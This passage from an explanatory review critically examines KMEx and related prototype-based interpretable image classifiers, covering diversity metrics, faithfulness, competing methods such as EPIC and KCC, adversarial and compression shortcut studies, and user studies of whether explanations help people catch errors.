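−(1/(M log M)) Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ

If a prototype is equally similar to every prototype, including itself, its shares are equal and its normalised entropy is 1. If it resembles only itself, the entropy is close to 0, so low scores mean that the prototypes are diverse.

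The score depends heavily on the scale of the embeddings. For KMEx, the similarity in this formula is the negative of the distance, which picks the same nearest prototype as the logarithmic score in the earlier example. If two prototypes are at a distance of 1 from each other, each has a similarity of 0 to itself and −1 to the other, which gives shares of 73% and 27% and a score of about 0.84. At a distance of 10, the other prototype's share is only about 0.005%, and the score is about 0.0007. Multiplying every number in the embeddings by ten would produce exactly this change without changing how KMEx classifies any image.

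The score also depends on the similarity function. ProtoPNet and ProtoVAE use the logarithmic one, whose value stays between 0 and log(1/ε) however far apart two prototypes are. If ε is 0.0001, a model with 50 prototypes cannot score below about 0.013. ProtoVAE scores 0.013 or 0.014 on every dataset, while KMEx scores 0.000 on six and 0.026 on CelebA. The gap on those six datasets may come entirely from the similarity functions, so it is not evidence that KMEx's prototypes are more varied.

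Gautam and colleagues also replaced the prototypes of the other models with k-means prototypes in the same embeddings:

| Model | Prototypes | MNIST | STL-10 | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLINT | Its own | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| FLINT | K-means | 0.455 | 0.530 | 0.520 |
| ProtoPNet | Its own | 0.172 | 0.120 | 0.715 |
| ProtoPNet | K-means | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.717 |
| ProtoVAE | Its own | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
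| ProtoVAE | K-means | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

K-means improved FLINT's scores a great deal but worsened ProtoPNet's on every dataset except STL-10. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's score worsened from 0.172 to 0.335. But the appendix shows the training images closest to ProtoPNet's own prototypes and to the k-means ones, and from these Gautam and colleagues find that k-means "drastically improves the diversity". ProtoPNet's own prototypes for the digits 1, 4, 5 and 7 look especially alike.

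*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026), a later paper by one of KMEx's two first authors, offers a possible explanation. It reports the cosine similarity between prototypes and image embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On MNIST, the average for ProtoPNet was 1.00 both with images of the prototype's own class and with images of other classes. For KMEx, the averages were 0.83 and 0.30. ProtoPNet's embeddings seem to point in almost the same direction. Prototypes in the middle of such data could easily be close together, and so score badly, even when they represent visibly different images.

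The diversity formula also doesn't use the images, so prototypes can score well by being far from each other, even if there are no data around them or they cover only a small part of the data. ProtoVAE may be an example. Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) report in *ProtoGMVAE* that ProtoVAE's prototypes tend to collapse into a small region and miss much of the variety in the data. When they trained ProtoVAE to distinguish odd from even digits on an unbalanced version of MNIST, most of its prototypes decoded into abstract shapes rather than recognisable digits. Blanchard and colleagues were presenting a competing model. They also rely partly on two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so the decoded images are stronger evidence.

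Rescaling the embeddings would not change a measure based on the angle between prototypes, like one that Schlinge and colleagues use. But such a measure would treat two prototypes in the same direction as identical even if they were far apart, which is why Monke and colleagues prefer ordinary distance.

### Facial attributes

A test on CelebA relies less on distances in the embedding space, because each face has labels for 40 attributes, such as glasses or a smile. Gautam and colleagues used these labels to examine how many attributes a model's prototypes capture and how well they reproduce correlations between attributes, such as lipstick and heavy make-up. They tried increasing numbers of prototypes and compared each model's own prototypes with k-means prototypes in the same embedding.

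With k-means, the results improved consistently as the number of prototypes grew, then levelled off. The loss terms that other models use to encourage diversity did not always improve coverage of the attributes. FLINT gained the most from k-means on both criteria. Its embedding apparently held much more information about the faces than its own prototypes captured, which is consistent with the large improvement in its diversity score.

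This is the most convincing of the diversity tests, because the encoder stays the same and people can recognise the attributes, but it covers only one dataset. A larger set of photographs would show more attributes even if they were picked at random, so the comparison between methods at the same number of prototypes matters more than the improvement with additional prototypes. The test also can't show whether the model uses an attribute, because a prototype's picture may include glasses even if the model doesn't use them to tell men from women.

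### How far the measures favour KMEx

KMEx has a built-in advantage on ghosting and on the faithfulness of relevance maps. K-means rarely leaves a group empty, and KMEx has the same encoder as the black-box model, so most of the calculation of their relevance maps is identical. The other three models have encoders with different weights and were not designed to reproduce that ResNet34's maps. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that KMEx "unsurprisingly" has no ghosting and that its faithful maps are "expected".

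Someone who converts a well-tested classifier wants the relevance maps to stay much the same, and the divergence measures how much they change. It isn't 0, so replacing only the final step does change the maps. The score is therefore a useful check on a conversion, even though KMEx's design almost guarantees that the maps stay similar. It is much weaker evidence that KMEx's explanations are better than those of ProtoPNet, whose higher accuracy on some datasets may come partly from using different pixels.

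Comparing two ordinary ResNet34s would help to interpret the divergence. If two such networks, trained separately on MNIST, differed by about 0.7, ProtoPNet's score of 0.749 would mostly reflect its separate training rather than its prototypes.

An outside benchmark might not be neutral either. Monke and colleagues note that prototype methods lack standard benchmarks and propose one called ProtoScore, mainly for data that change over time, such as sensor readings, but also for images. It judges prototypes against k-means clusters of the embeddings, which would probably favour KMEx again. The advantage might be smaller, since ProtoScore clusters the whole dataset at once and KMEx clusters each class separately.

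## What the converted model explains, and whether people can use it

### Which model does KMEx explain?

After conversion, a developer has two models that share an encoder but reach their decisions differently. The prototypes explain the converted model's decisions. Gautam and colleagues write that KMEx is "not a post-hoc explainability method per se" because it produces another model. If a hospital kept its original classifier and used KMEx only to explain that classifier's decisions, it would be explaining one model with another, which is what Rudin objects to. The objection would not apply if the hospital switched to the converted model.

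How much this matters depends on how often the two models disagree. Gautam and colleagues compare accuracies and relevance maps, but they do not report how often the models agree. The accuracies show only that the two models disagree on at most 29.1% of images for CIFAR-10 and 43.0% for the 200 bird species. The true rates are probably much lower, since both models start from the same embedding.

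Anyone who has both models can measure the rate by running them on the same images, which should be images that neither model was trained on. When Boubekki and Clemmensen repeated the conversion on birds, the original and the KMEx model both classified 100% of the training images correctly, so they agreed on practically all of them, but each was wrong on more than a fifth of the test images.

Another method avoids the question by leaving the predictions alone. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, also start from a trained network, but they keep its final classifier. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image, and the network averages these lists before the final layer multiplies the average by a weight matrix A. EPIC multiplies every patch's list by an invertible matrix U and replaces A with AU⁻¹. The two changes cancel:

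AU⁻¹ · average(Uz) = A · average(z)

Each position in the new lists serves as a prototype, and the user sees the five training images that activate it most strongly. Borycki and colleagues train U so that a patch that strongly activates one position has values near zero in the others. A ResNet50 is 80.8% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before and after this change. EPIC requires a network that ends in an averaging step and a single linear layer, while KMEx needs only an embedding.

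### An ordinary classifier already fits the definition

Boubekki and Clemmensen define a self-explainable model as one that compares the encoder's output with prototypes and turns the similarities into class scores with a simple operation. They prove that an ordinary convolutional classifier, such as a ResNet34, already meets this definition.

The proof needs only one property of averages. Let h₁, …, h_R be the lists of numbers for the R patches of an image, and let cⱼ be the final layer's weights for class j. Leaving out a constant, the score for that class is

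((1/R) Σᵣ hᵣ) · cⱼ = (1/R) Σᵣ (hᵣ · cⱼ)

Suppose there are two patches, (2,0) and (0,4), and the weights for class j are cⱼ = (1,3). The average patch is (1,2), which gives a score of 7. Scoring the patches separately gives 2 and 12, which also average 7. One can therefore call cⱼ the prototype of class j, call its product with a patch their similarity, and describe the network as averaging these similarities.

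The conversion changes nothing in the network, so nobody understands it any better than before. Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that the apparent black-box nature of these networks is not inherent and that reinterpretation can reduce it. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the definition is too weak, because it restricts the form of the last step but doesn't require prototypes that a person could learn anything from.

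The classifier's weights make poor prototypes. The average cosine similarity between a class's weights and the embeddings of its images was 0.48 on MNIST, 0.46 on STL-10 and 0.51 on birds. For KMEx prototypes, it was between 0.79 and 0.93. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so the training image closest to a weight vector could be a poor guide to the class. In a two-dimensional projection of twenty sparrow species, the weight vectors were rarely near their own species, while the KMEx prototypes lay inside the clusters.

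Much of this difference arises because KMEx averages embeddings to make its prototypes, whereas training chooses the weights to separate classes. Still, KMEx has an advantage in that its prototypes represent groups of images that people can look at. But KMEx doesn't explain why the encoder placed a particular X-ray close to a particular prototype.

### The cost of looking further inside

Boubekki and Clemmensen tried clustering what the encoder produces for parts of an image, at two depths. The first version assigns each patch at the encoder's output to its nearest prototype and predicts the class with the most patches. The second also uses the outputs of two earlier blocks of layers, which it stretches to a common resolution and joins. Both versions divide the image into regions whose parts the network treats alike, and the regions are finer when the earlier layers are included. A user can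 compare each region with similar patches from the training images.

| Model | MNIST | STL-10 | Birds (CUB-200) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ResNet34 | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| KMEx | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Patches at the encoder's output | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Patches from the last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |

According to the abstract, using earlier layers causes "a slight reduction in predictive performance". That is fair for MNIST, but on bird images accuracy falls by a third.

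The patch version of KMEx that Gautam and colleagues tried also lost accuracy on birds, probably in part because every patch gets an equal vote. A patch of sky then counts as much as a patch showing the beak, whereas in the original network a patch with weak activations adds little to the average.

Some of that version's prototypes are background patches, which Gautam and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to use background cues. This is weak evidence, because k-means will place prototypes on the background whenever many patches show it, whether or not the original classifier used them.

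### Close in the embedding, different to the eye

"This looks like that" is a good explanation only if images close together in the embedding also look alike to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this on three ProtoPNets trained to recognise birds.

In one experiment, they chose a prototype of a bird's head that the network had correctly matched to the head in a test image. They then searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere while changing no pixel by more than 8 of the 255 brightness levels. People couldn't see the noise, but it made the network match the prototype to the bird's stomach, with a very high similarity score. The network still identified the species correctly.

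In the other experiment, which needed no deliberate attack, the team saved the training images of 100 of the 200 species as heavily compressed JPEG files. This compression leaves traces that people barely notice. When the team gave the trained networks uncompressed test images of these species, the similarity scores dropped sharply and accuracy fell, although the images looked the same. The networks had learned to rely on the compression traces, and their explanations did not reveal this.

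Hoffmann and colleagues did not test KMEx, which compares whole images and so has no matching patch to move. Their compression result probably carries over, since KMEx also measures distances in an embedding that was not trained to agree with human judgement. A shortcut based on compression would be harder to find than the text in the X-rays, because compression affects the whole image and a relevance map would not highlight a specific region. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution especially in medical imaging, where people are less likely to notice a nonsensical match than they are with birds.

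Kampffmeyer and others have since measured likeness directly, although for time series rather than images. *ProtoX-AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues, 2026) compares KMEx with a new model, also called ProtoX-AD, which learns its prototypes during training and has a decoder to draw them. The task was to detect unusual curves, such as night-time water flows that suggest a leak. In one setting of the water data, with five prototypes per class, the average difference between a curve and the prototype offered as its explanation was 0.388 for KMEx and 0.333 for ProtoX-AD. ProtoX-AD's prototypes were closer to the curves on all the datasets.

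Part of this gap may come from how the two methods display a prototype. KMEx shows a real example with its own peaks, while the decoder produces a smoother curve. A smooth curve is often closer to a new example than another real example is.

### Does the nearest prototype settle the class?

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, found a different problem in ProtoPNet. Two images can have the same explanation but different predictions. They illustrate this with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. Each class score is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to those prototypes.

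| | Emperor beak | Emperor neck patch | Black back, white belly | Royal beak | Royal crest | Class score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for emperor | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | |
| Weight for royal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | |
| Similarities, first image | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | Emperor 47, royal 115 |
| Similarities, second image | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | Emperor 137, royal 115 |

If the network shows only the strongest match, the explanation for both images is a royal beak with a similarity of 8. But it classifies the second bird as an emperor penguin, because two weaker matches together outweigh the beak.

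Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the strongest matches a user would need to see before the prediction was certain. For a ProtoPNet trained on birds, the average was 239, while such models usually display about ten. In a follow-up, *Beyond $L_2$*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extend the calculation to other designs. The smallest average on the same birds was 18, for PIP-Net, a prototype model in which few prototypes count towards each class.

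With KMEx, any two images with the same nearest prototype get the same class, so that prototype is enough to determine the class unless there is a tie. The user has to know that it is the nearest, because an image can be very similar to one prototype and even more similar to another.

However, a user who sees only the nearest prototype cannot tell how close the decision was. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a new image at (4.5, 3.4) is narrowly classified as A, because its squared distance is 8.01 from A's prototype at (6, 1) and 9.01 from B's at (3, 6). Moving the image to (4.5, 3.6) swaps the two distances and changes the class to B.

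For ProtoPNet, the length of a complete explanation gives some warning that a prediction may be wrong. On birds, guaranteeing the model's prediction took 217 matches on average when it was correct and 352 when it was incorrect. A KMEx explanation always has a length of one, so its length gives no such warning. Showing the nearest prototype of the second-best class, with both distances, would restore some of this information with little extra effort.

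### Keypoint Counting Classifiers

Members of Kampffmeyer's own group have criticised KMEx for showing too little. Wickstrøm, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Keypoint Counting Classifiers*, object that its nearest-prototype rule allows only a single image as the basis of an explanation. Their alternative, KCC, is for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small squares and produce a list of numbers for each. It also needs no training:

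1. Separate the object from the background and divide it into 8 or 12 segments. The centre of each segment is a keypoint.
2. Match a keypoint in the new image with one in a prototype image if each is the other's closest match.
3. Count the matches for each class and choose the class with the most.

Users see pairs of matching points, such as one beak matched to another, on about two prototype images. Every match has equal weight, so users can follow the decision just by counting matches. The earlier steps are less transparent, since KCC relies on two other large networks to find the object.

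Wickstrøm and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two methods using DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder that they did not adapt to any of the tasks. This setting has no original classifier, so there is no question of which model KMEx explains.

| Task | KMEx | KCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 85.0% | 82.2% |
| Cars | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 94.0% | 90.0% |

KMEx is more accurate on birds than the 79.2% they list for ProtoPNet, which trains on the task, but far less accurate on cars than ProtoPNet's 86.1%. Its accuracy depends heavily on the encoder. With CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, KMEx improved to 68.3% on cars but dropped to 61.0% on birds.

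### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

The same paper includes a user study with 51 participants, most of whom knew a lot about AI and little about birds. After a short lecture on KMEx, KCC and PIP-Net, they judged explanations from all three. For each method, the team selected six correct and six incorrect predictions, and each participant saw a random three of the twelve with the species names hidden. Participants rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct, how good the explanation was and how easy it was to understand.

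| | KMEx | KCC | PIP-Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of explanation | Heatmap | Keypoints | Boxes |
| Correct predictions recognised | 85.7% | 88.2% | 77.9% |
| Incorrect predictions recognised | 35.5% | 35.1% | 46.1% |
| Quality when correct (1 to 4) | 2.84 | 3.34 | 3.06 |
| Quality when incorrect (1 to 4) | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| Preferred by | 41.2% | 41.2% | 17.6% |

Participants accepted most predictions, whether right or wrong. With 51 people and three examples each, there were 153 answers per method, and the percentages fit 93 right answers for KMEx, 94 for KCC and 95 for PIP-Net. All three are about 61% or 62%, when guessing would give 50%. Participants therefore told right predictions from wrong ones about equally well with each method, though they believed some methods more readily than others. They accepted about 115 of the 153 KMEx predictions, of which only 77 were correct.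 Wickstrøm and colleagues instead emphasise that KCC had the highest quality ratings and that participants recognised its correct predictions significantly more often than PIP-Net's.

Gautam and colleagues show images that KMEx misclassified next to their nearest prototypes. They note that the two look very similar and regard this as a sign that the decisions are meaningful. The similarity also makes the errors hard to catch. KMEx misclassifies an image when it lies close to a prototype of the wrong class, and if the two look alike, the explanation makes the mistake more convincing.

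EPIC has the same problem as KMEx. In a similar study with 60 participants, Borycki and colleagues found that people recognised 61.1% of correct predictions on birds and 29.4% of incorrect ones. Wickstrøm and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. They add that participants who rejected a prediction felt more confident with KCC than with the other methods, though that confidence is useful only if the rejection is right.

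The study can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of its display, because KMEx appeared only with heatmaps and KCC only with keypoints. Showing KMEx's nearest image without a heatmap might have produced different ratings. The study used only twelve examples per method, and half of them were errors, a much higher share than users of an accurate classifier would see. A radiologist would see the predicted class and know the subject, so the percentages may not apply in a hospital. The study also had no group that judged predictions without an explanation, so it can't show whether KMEx made people better or worse at spotting mistakes.
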